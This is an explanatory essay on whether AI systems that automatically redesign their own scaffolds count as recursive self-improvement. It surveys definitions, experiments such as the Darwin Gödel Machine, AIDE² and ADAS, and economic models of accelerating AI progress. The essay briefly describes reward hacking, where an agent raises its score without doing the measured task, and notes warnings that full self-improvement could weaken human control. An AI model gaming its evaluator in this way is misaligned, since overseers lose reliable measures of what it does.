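# Do AI systems that redesign their own scaffolds and workflows support the case for recursive self-improvement?

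## What is a scaffold, and when does redesigning one count as recursive self-improvement?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The idea dates from the 1960s and was theoretical for most of its history, but since 2023 researchers have built working systems that achieve a limited part of it. These systems leave the language model unchanged and automatically redesign its scaffold, the program that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and order of work. Many papers from 2026 call this program a harness. Some of the systems redesign scaffolds for other AI agents, and some rewrite their own.

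Whether such systems are evidence for recursive self-improvement depends partly on results and partly on what the term means, which varies widely among researchers. A coding agent that fixes more bugs than it did last month has become better at fixing bugs, but not necessarily at improving coding agents. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the field, reserves "recursive" for the second kind of gain, in which what a system achieves in one round raises its productivity in the next.

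### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it returns, and a model is frozen if its weights stay the same throughout an experiment. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a base model, the trained model at its core, coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent if it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not if it only answers once.

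The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents edit their own code, starts with an agent simple enough to illustrate what a scaffold does. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes this agent as a frozen base model with two tools, a Bash command line for running programs and an editor for changing files. The agent tries to fix real bugs reported in public software projects, and hidden tests check its fixes. The base model cannot open a file by itself. The scaffold gives it the bug report, then repeatedly passes its commands to the computer and returns the output until there is a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code.

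The workflow is the part of the scaffold that determines which steps and model calls happen and in what order. Here the steps are roughly to inspect files, edit them, run tests and submit a patch. A different workflow around the same base model might produce several patches and use one more model call to rank them. The agent may then fix more bugs even though the model's weights haven't changed.

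Working on the scaffold has practical advantages. Ren and colleagues describe changing the weights as the slower and more stable way to improve an agent, and changing the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. A scaffold is also ordinary text and code, which people can inspect and language models are good at writing. Chen and colleagues therefore regard it as the most concrete place where an agent can rewrite itself.

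### One round of automatic redesign

Automatic redesign involves two roles. The task agent does the scored work, such as fixing bugs. The meta agent, a model-driven program, proposes changes to the task agent. One program can fill both roles, or two programs can fill one each.

Suppose that the task agent's editor can only overwrite whole files. To change one line in a long file, the base model has to reproduce every other line correctly, and sometimes it fails. A round of redesign begins when the meta agent reads the logs of past attempts, which record what the base model saw, wrote and ran. It notices the damaged files and proposes a second editing tool, one that replaces an exact string and works only where that string occurs once. It then writes the code for this tool into the scaffold. The new version of the task agent works through a set of benchmark tasks, and its score goes back to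 the search. (The case is simplified, but Li and colleagues list just such a string-replacement tool among the changes that the Darwin Gödel Machine made.)

A rule that people chose beforehand then determines whether the new version is kept. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives any new version that runs and can still edit code, so a version with a mediocre score can become the ancestor of a good one. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, has a stricter rule. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

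The evaluator is the test, benchmark or judge behind such decisions. Chen and colleagues use the term for anything that gives a signal of a candidate's quality, from a formal proof checker to a human rater. In their definition of self-improvement, "better" means better according to some evaluator. If the evaluator has a loophole, the search can find it. An agent is reward hacking when it raises its measured score without doing what the score should measure. Srikanth and colleagues guard against this by showing the agent one score while it works and selecting on another, computed from data that the agent never sees.

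### From Good's argument to present-day loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to result (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

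The argument depends on the word "every". Good's machine is better at designing machines because it is better at everything, so nobody has to show separately that its general ability carries over to design. A coding agent, however, improves on particular tasks, and an experiment has to establish whether those gains extend to improving agents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", used it in 2008 in a more specific sense. According to a summary on the aggregator Feedbagel, he meant an AI that applies its intelligence to the cognitive machinery that produces that intelligence. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum most closely associated with his ideas, distinguishes an agent that only improves itself, which may make linear gains, from one that also improves its ability to make improvements. In the entry's account, each of the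 second agent's steps yields more than the last, so growth becomes exponential. The distinction is right, but that growth may not follow, because the remaining improvements may also become harder to find.

Early designs for such a system needed a way to tell whether a change was good. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, generated and modified its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite raised its expected utility. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software, so present-day systems run the changed version and measure its performance, as Srikanth and colleagues note of the Gödel machine's successors. The evidence for an accepted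 change is therefore only a score on a sample of tasks, and that score is often noisy.

### Competing definitions

Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives the most demanding definition of recursive self-improvement in current use. It applies the term to an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that no system can do this yet. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, but people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

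Redesigning a scaffold around a frozen model cannot meet Anthropic's definition, however large the gain, because it doesn't produce a new model. At most, it could help by making the agents that work on the next model more productive. The definition also specifies who does the work but not how quickly. An AI could in principle design its successor without human help and still take longer than a human team would. Full autonomy and acceleration are therefore separate properties, even if people who worry about one usually expect the other.

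Li and colleagues start from the opposite end and look for something that existing systems can already satisfy. They call it recursive self-design, a narrower notion than recursive self-improvement because it covers only changes to the design of the agent. It has four conditions:

- There is a target AI system whose architecture, tools, workflow, prompts, memory or code a modifier can inspect and change.
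- An AI-driven process proposes the changes, as opposed to chance or a human programmer.
- Feedback from an external task influences which versions survive.
- Surviving versions can serve as the starting point for later rounds.

Rewriting the weights is not among the conditions. Li and colleagues do want more than the tuning of settings, and they express the difference in two formulas. In ordinary optimisation the space of possible designs, D, stays the same while a search procedure Ω moves a candidate x around inside it:

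x(t+1) = Ω(x(t); D)

In recursive self-design, the system S that searches and acts is itself what changes, in response to feedback R and within constraints C such as a sandbox or human oversight:

S(t+1) = Ψ(S(t), R(t), C(t))

On this account, a search that only adjusts how often an agent retries a failed step would be weak evidence of self-design. A new editing tool or a new way of summarising a long history would be stronger evidence, because it changes how the agent approaches its tasks. The distinction is not sharp, because a retry rule is also part of the workflow, but it excludes much routine tuning.

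The second formula makes each design depend on the previous one, but it doesn't require S(t+1) to be any better than S(t) at producing the next design. A system could meet all four conditions for a hundred rounds without getting better at making improvements. Other definitions have the same gap. For its census of self-improving systems, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) requires that the modified system become the basis of the next round and that there be a measured result on a named benchmark. Srikanth and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

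"Becomes the agent that the next round edits" can describe two arrangements. In one, a meta agent that never changes keeps editing a task agent, so the improved task agent is only the thing being edited. In the other, the improved version also does the editing. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) counts only the second arrangement as self-improving, so it excludes ADAS, an earlier system with a separate meta agent. The reason for the distinction is the hope that gains will compound. If one program fills both roles, any gain in its coding skill is available when it next edits its own code. That hope is reasonable, but the arrangement alone is not evidence that gains compound.

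Other researchers draw the line in the same place. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses three levels that Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. Self-modification changes a system's code without necessarily improving it. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the capability to improve. According to the paper, no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level by July 2026. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between systems that repeat a fixed loop and systems that change the loop. This criterion differs slightly from Yampolskiy's, since an agent can change its improvement loop and make it worse.

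Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers 1,250 papers, sort systems along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment, which includes its scaffold; its weights, through training; its evaluator; or the process of AI research. The second is how closed the loop is. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may select changes while people audit the outcome, or there may be no human review. They also distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all the papers fall into the bounded category.

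The survey usefully shows how much of the field depends on tests that people wrote, but its central distinction fits scaffold research less well. A meta agent that rewrites its own procedure for proposing changes, while people keep the benchmark as a fixed anchor, belongs fully to neither side of that distinction. It is also the case in which researchers can most easily measure whether the ability to improve has risen, because without a fixed anchor they would have no common scale for comparing the old and new versions.

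Weco AI published its own four-level scale in July 2026. *RSI Lab*, a demonstration site by iCompaas, reproduces the levels and Weco's view of where existing systems stand.

| Level | Condition | Weco's placement of systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0, delegation | The system runs its own improvement loop from start to finish, but improves more slowly than human researchers would improve it | Probably the Darwin Gödel Machine and two related systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and HyperAgents |
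| 1, net positive | The system improves itself more efficiently than people improve the same system by hand | AIDE² |
| 2, ignition | A newer version is a better improver than its predecessor at the same budget | None |
| 3, inflection | Gains grow from one generation to the next although effort stays fixed | None |

For Level 1, Weco requires a fair human baseline, a sustained run of improvements, gains across several benchmarks, and fixed budgets. One reason for caution is that Weco is grading its own product and places it above its competitors. But the company did not claim Level 2, and Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software firm's blog post, quotes the company as saying "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

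Level 1 compares the system with human engineers, while Level 2 compares it with its own predecessor, so a system can reach Level 2 without reaching Level 1. A slow system would do this if each version were better at making improvements than the last. For an argument about acceleration, it would be more interesting than a system that reached only Level 1.

### The objection about the "self"

Eryk Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press in November 2026, asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He cites a remark by Chen and colleagues that every improvement loop depends on the claim that some signal can replace human judgment. So-called self-improvement is then only as good as the automatic signal installed for a given task. Something has to generate that signal, and something has to change it when it stops working. Salvaggio argues that a model cannot currently generate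 equally good signals across the different layers of its own architecture. He adds that agents running as copies of one trained model tend to converge on the same choices, and he compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

Scaffold research offers some support for this objection. In the coding agent above, the weights never change, and people wrote the benchmark and set the rule for keeping versions. In the main AIDE² experiment, the outer agent, which proposed the rewrites, ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. It is hard to say that a single "self" was improving there.

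The best reply is that the argument for acceleration doesn't require a system to improve itself. Good's machine designs other machines, and Anthropic's definition is about a successor. Both need a causal link, in which the product of one round makes the next round more productive. Researchers can look for that link with almost any boundary around the system, as long as they state the boundary and keep it fixed. If it encloses a frozen base model and its scaffold, for example, they can use the rewritten scaffold as the meta agent and see whether it produces better agents than the old one did. If it does, something inside the boundary has become better at making improvements.

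This answers the question of identity, but not the point about signals. If people wrote the evaluator and never change it, the experiment can measure only the improvements that the evaluator scores, and nothing in the loop can reveal that the target is wrong. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which models were given research questions from unpublished conference submissions to investigate. They managed the engineering but failed to identify when an approach had stopped working and they should start again. That finding has limited relevance to a loop with a clear numerical score, but it matters a great deal to any inference from success in such loops to the automation of AI research as a whole. The worry about variety amounts to a prediction that a search relying on one frozen model should run short of new ideas and its gains should shrink.

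### Three tests

The definitions differ mainly in which gains they require. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey with the same main title as Chen and colleagues' survey, Wen (2026) states that "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement." Wen distinguishes gains on tasks from the retention of earlier abilities and from better procedures for making updates. For experiments on scaffolds, most of the dispute concerns three questions.

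**Does the task score rise?** This test compares the redesigned agent's score with the starting agent's. Both agents need the same base model and the same budget, since a scaffold could otherwise score higher just by calling the model ten times as often. The tasks should also be held out from the search and used only to measure its result. This is the easiest of the tests to run, and passing it shows that automatic redesign works as an engineering method.

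**Does the agent get better at improving agents?** This test uses the redesigned agent as the meta agent. Let I(m, a) be the gain in score that meta agent m achieves when it starts from task agent a and works for a fixed number of rounds on a fixed budget. The test compares I(new, a) with I(old, a), using the same a for both. Srikanth and colleagues ran a comparison of this type, which they called the ignition test, between one of their evolved agents and a human-designed meta agent. The result was inconclusive, with three runs on each side. The test takes considerable resources because each measurement of I requires a complete search and is noisy.

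Many researchers therefore use the task score as a proxy for an agent's skill at improving its scaffold. This is somewhat plausible for coding agents, since repairing someone else's program and editing one's own scaffold are both programming. But a workflow that ranks five candidate patches may raise the number of bugs solved without improving the agent's judgment about which part of a scaffold to change. A meta agent can even propose an edit that destroys the new version's ability to edit code, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine checks for that ability before keeping a new version.

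**Does each round's gain hold up or grow?** If g(k) is the best score after round k, the next round's gain is g(k+1) − g(k), measured with the same budget for every round. Consider a hypothetical agent that starts at 20% of tasks solved and reaches 30%, 36% and 39% in three rounds. It passes the first test but fails the third, because its gains shrink from 10 to 6 to 3 percentage points. These scores don't settle the second test. The meta agent may have become more skilled while the remaining improvements became harder to find, or its skill may not have changed at all. Gains can also appear to grow without any increase in the ability to improve if a lucky discovery comes late in a short run.

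The choice of scale can also decide the result. A score cannot exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must eventually shrink, even for a system that is speeding up by every other measure. An agent that moves from 80% to 90% and then to 95% gains 10 points and then 5, but it halves its failure rate each time. Researchers running the third test need to choose a scale before the search starts and use tasks hard enough to keep the agent's score well below 100%.

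## How could better scaffolds make AI development accelerate?

The argument that better scaffolds could make AI development accelerate has five premises:

1. A better scaffold raises what a fixed base model can do.
2. Language models can design better scaffolds.
3. An agent with a better scaffold is also better at designing scaffolds.
4. The same agent is better at AI research in general, including the research behind new models.
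5. The returns to further work do not fall so fast that they cancel these gains.

Better scaffolds create a feedback loop only if the agents they improve are also better at designing scaffolds. The loop extends to AI development as a whole only if those agents also help build better models. Whether it then speeds up or fades depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

### Who makes the argument

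In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026) expects scaffolds to be the first target of recursive self-improvement. She thinks it unlikely that, in the near term, the process will begin with a model that rewrites its own weights. She expects general mechanisms to gradually replace the hand-written rules in scaffolds. Mature scaffolds would then support automated research that improves the models, and smarter models would keep the scaffolds from becoming too elaborate to maintain. Researchers have already made some progress in this direction. They first optimised prompts, then the information in the model's context, then workflows, then the scaffold's code, and finally the code that does the optimising.

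Weng claims that the process starts with scaffolds, but she doesn't expect them to sustain it alone. Many scaffold improvements may eventually become part of the model's own behaviour, much as prompt tricks mattered less once models learned to follow instructions. Some gains would then not accumulate across generations, since a new model that plans well by itself would gain little from a scaffold that made the old one plan.

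Forethought, a research organisation, makes a broader version of the argument. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to automate AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop even without additional chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses "software" to mean every source of AI progress other than more compute, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning and scaffolding, so scaffold redesign is one part of this loop. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

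### How well the evidence supports the premises

There is good evidence that scaffolds affect performance and that software can improve them automatically. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a system raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 by optimising the agent's scaffold without changing the model.

The ability of the model redesigning the scaffold matters too. Weng points to STOP, a 2023 system in which a program for improving other programs is applied to itself. With GPT-4 as the base model, average performance on the downstream tasks rose over successive rounds, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral it fell. The recursive structure was the same in each case, so the success of a loop that doesn't improve the base model may depend on how good that model is to begin with.

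The link from better agents to better scaffold design is less certain. *Harness Self-Evolution*, an online guide, summarises a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues that distinguishes the ability to write useful scaffold updates from the ability to benefit from them. The two abilities did not reliably correlate with each other, or with how well a model solved tasks in the first place. If that holds generally, a rise in an agent's benchmark score is poor evidence that it has become better at designing scaffolds.

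Research on new models requires even more. Weng describes a test in which Trehan and Chopra gave language models basic tools and asked them to turn ideas into finished papers. Human experts picked four ideas for the full process, and the models completed one. Some of the failures look like scaffold problems, such as losing important details over a long project, which better record-keeping could prevent. Others were failures of judgement, such as declaring success on noisy results or running experiments that worked but didn't answer the right question. It is less obvious what scaffold changes would fix those.

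### What fast and cheap changes contribute

Eth and Davidson identify two main bottlenecks to a software feedback loop: the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the cost of experiments. They see possible ways around both. Changing a scaffold largely avoids the training delay, because a round of redesign can be over within hours. The result is also easy to share. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports that its system's gains carried over to other tasks and other models, and the system is openly released.

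The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows more clearly what speed contributes. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for improvements, similar to the one for infectious diseases. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, counting only the part that survives testing and deployment, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

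The length of the cycle limits how quickly the effect can grow, but it does not change the reproduction number. Even with unlimited research capacity, an improvement cannot multiply by more than that number in each cycle. If the number is 1.5, an initial advantage could multiply at most 2.25 times in a year with six-month cycles, and about 130 times with one-month cycles. If the number is 0.8, shorter cycles would only make the advantage fade sooner. Quick scaffold changes could therefore make a self-amplifying loop much faster, but they cannot by themselves make a fading loop self-amplifying.

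Easy copying can help AI development accelerate, because Burtsev shows that a group of organisations can be self-amplifying even if none of its members is. For example, two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and a further 0.4 from the other's. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, but the pair has a combined reproduction number of 1.1, so their gains would grow. Openly released scaffolds are one way for improvements to pass between laboratories, although nobody has measured how large the transfer is.

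Burtsev also warns against inferring the reproduction number from the speed of progress. More compute or researchers can produce rapid gains in a system whose number is below 1, and progress may look ordinary for some time after the number rises above 1.

### What a scaffold is worth in training compute

Comparing scaffolds with other sources of progress requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one for "post-training enhancements", techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. They sorted these into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of selecting among several solutions, and data generation. (All but the last would usually count as part of the scaffold in the sense used here.)

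An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. If a model with a new tool performs as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5. According to Epoch AI's summary under the same title, some enhancements improved performance by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

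Those figures describe the models of 2023, but the unit is still useful because researchers often measure software progress the same way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains that better software has historically reduced the training compute needed for the same capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the required compute falls to a third each year. At that rate, an enhancement worth 5 times the training compute equals about a year and a half of software progress, and one worth 20 times equals about two years and nine months.

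The comparison is rough, since an enhancement may help greatly with one kind of task and not at all with another. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, acknowledges problems with the measure itself, parameter estimates based on little data, and reliance on an ill-defined "average task". It also calls for experiments on how enhancements combine. Two scaffold changes that are each equivalent to 5 times the compute would together be equivalent to 25 times if their effects multiplied, but to little more than 5 times if both fixed the same failures.

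More recent results are often reported in benchmark points, such as the rise from 69.7 to 77.0 above, and converting them to training compute would require a curve that relates the two. Even an accurate conversion would measure only one gain, while acceleration requires later gains to be larger or to come sooner.

### A growth model

Suppose a system improves by 50% in its first round, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third, and so on. It reaches 1.5 times its starting level after one round and 1.875 times after two, then levels off near 2.4 times. A second system has the same first round but keeps gaining 50% each round, and it reaches about 58 times its starting level after ten rounds.

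Economists have a standard way to describe what separates such cases. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and researchers have since adapted it to AI. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much an AI developer gets out of a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is then

growth rate = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

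where c is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how well research effort adds up when people or agents work in parallel. It is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers make somewhat less than twice as much progress. The exponent β reflects how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If β is 0.25, for example, a sixteenfold improvement in software halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.

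As long as people do the research, L doesn't depend on A, and steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. Now suppose that AI does all of the research. With software that is twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research work, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate = c′ · A^λ · A^(−β) = c′ · A^(λ−β)

where c′ is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. The usual summary is the returns parameter, r = λ/β:

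- If r is above 1, progress accelerates.
- If r equals 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate, like the steady 50% a round.
- If r is below 1, growth slows down.

When r is below 1, software in this model still improves without limit, but more and more slowly. The example in which improvement stops near 2.4 times is more pessimistic and would need an additional assumption, such as a limit on how good the scaffold can get.

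The assumption that AI does all the research matters because acceleration is harder to reach when humans still do some of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research labour as the sum of human and AI labour. If AI supplies a share s of the total and human labour is constant, a 1% improvement in software raises total labour by only s%. The condition for acceleration becomes s · r > 1. If r is 1.2, AI would have to supply more than five-sixths of all research labour before progress accelerated by itself.

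### Estimates of the returns parameter

Researchers can estimate r from historical data. When software grows at a constant rate, L^λ must rise just fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β), so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Forethought starts from computer vision data, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population, and then makes several adjustments.

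| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable, as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Post-training enhancements, including scaffolds, add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to work with | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

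The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought puts the chance that progress at first accelerates at about 60%. Several steps are judgements based on little data, including the one for post-training enhancements. That step multiplies the estimate by about 1.45, although Forethought notes that such enhancements may have strongly diminishing returns while the base model stays the same. Without this step, and with the later ones kept in proportion, the final estimate would be about 0.8. The median case for acceleration therefore depends on continued gains from scaffolds, fine-tuning and similar techniques.

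An r of 1.2 would also mean a gentle acceleration. With Forethought's median values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. Much of the speed in its scenario comes from an initial jump, when full automation multiplies the pace of software progress by 8 (the median estimate). On these assumptions, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

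Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more sceptical of the underlying data. They use the number of published papers to measure research effort and get central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty. But papers on language don't capture all the research that language models draw on. For example, residual connections, a standard component of language models, owe much to computer vision. When they instead measure effort by the growth in OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 onwards, their figures imply an r just under 1, but this measure leaves out academic research.

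### The compute objection

AI research needs labour to produce ideas and compute to run experiments. If the two inputs are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, adding more AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon stops helping. The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute measures how easily one can replace the other. They are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

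The difference is very large when labour becomes abundant. The table gives a made-up case in which compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |

According to Whitfill and Wu, if the elasticity is above 1, software progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour in research must exceed 1. If it is below 1, progress can accelerate only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. Human researchers could then produce an acceleration without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

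They then estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in this period, so if compute and labor are good substitutes, companies should have used far more compute per employee. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

The other estimate assumes that a realistic experiment needs more compute as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the raw amount of compute with the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that it could support. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without adding experiments.

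The data are not good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The experiment-based estimate is more vulnerable. Its regression controls for training compute, but its outcome is also calculated from training compute, so the nearly perfect fit is little reassurance. The other estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu use a different method.

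In the middle case, an elasticity of 1, Ho and Whitfill give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour the remaining third. This divides every estimate of r by three, bringing them all below 1. Forethought's two deductions for fixed compute are nearly as large, together reducing r from 4 to 1.7. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the earlier steps, where Forethought raises its estimate from 1.4 to 4 to account for gains in capability and post-training enhancements.

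Scaffold research is less exposed to this objection than most AI research, because testing a scaffold requires no training run. Forethought makes the same point about post-training enhancements in general. But testing still uses compute, because the model has to run through a set of tasks with each candidate scaffold. A meta agent that can propose a thousand redesigns a day is of limited use if there is only enough compute to test ten.

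### A calibration from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, avoid the disputed term "recursive self-improvement" and ask when AI capabilities would undergo a self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that AI systems are enough to make progress speed up while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

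- the return to research, which is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort;
- the proportional rise in research effort for each unit of AI capability;
- the rise in capability for each proportional improvement in software.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Scores on the index rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. Each additional point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

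The best available figure is lower, at a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is 9% per point compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

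The result is sensitive to the first quantity. One estimate they list puts software progress at tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, not just pretraining. With this number and the others unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, below the 9%. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR, which evaluates AI systems, call the effect of capabilities on the rate of software progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. They do not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

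An acceleration could also be confined to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. Software progress can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into it. A scaffold search that made agents excellent at optimising code could therefore strengthen this feedback loop while adding little to what AI can do elsewhere.

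The part of the paper that bears most directly on scaffolds concerns "growth spurts", which occur when AI improves only some of the components that progress depends on. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, and they give getting more out of an existing model as an example. A component may have a low ceiling. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for instance, can become at most twice as fast. Or the components that AI does not improve may become the bottleneck. In one of their examples the costs of two necessary processes add up, so that overall efficiency A follows

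1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose this held for the base model (A₁) and its scaffold (A₂), and both started equally efficient. A scaffold ten times as efficient would multiply overall efficiency by only 1.8, and no scaffold could more than double it unless the model also improved.

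## How much is gained when a fixed meta agent designs scaffolds for other agents?

In the simplest experiments on scaffold redesign, the meta agent keeps the same model, instructions and procedure throughout, and only the task agent changes. A large gain here shows that automatic redesign works, but not that the meta agent has improved. The gain can also look larger than it is if the starting scaffold is poor, or if the redesigned agent makes many more model calls.

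### Agents written as code

Most early methods for automatic redesign only reworded an agent's prompts. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a meta agent write each new agent as a Python function, which receives a task and returns an answer. In between, the function can call the language model any number of times, with any prompts and in any order. The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and researchers usually call the system ADAS. Its search works as follows:

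1. People fill an archive with known hand-made agents. One of them asks the model to reason step by step, for example, and another has the model criticise and revise its own answer.
2. The meta agent, which runs on GPT-4, receives the whole archive with its scores and a prompt asking for an "interestingly new" design. It describes an idea, writes the code, and revises the result twice to check that the design is new and the code correct.
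3. The new agent, which runs on the cheaper GPT-3.5, answers a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five chances to repair it.
4. The new agent enters the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

A search lasted 25 or 30 rounds and cost $300 to $500. The table gives scores on separate test questions. For four of the benchmarks, Hu and colleagues also ran a search that began with an empty archive.

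| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Best agent from the search | Search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU, questions on many subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC, grid puzzles | 8.0 | 13.7 | not reported |

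The gains over hand-made agents are large in reading and mathematics, but on the other three benchmarks the confidence intervals of the discovered and hand-made agents overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had enough knowledge for the reading and mathematics questions and mostly made slips, which a good workflow can catch, but that no workflow can supply missing scientific facts. In mathematics, the search with an empty archive scored 14 points higher than the standard search. The standard search's gain over the best hand-made agent was about as large, so a single search gives only a rough estimate of how well the method works.

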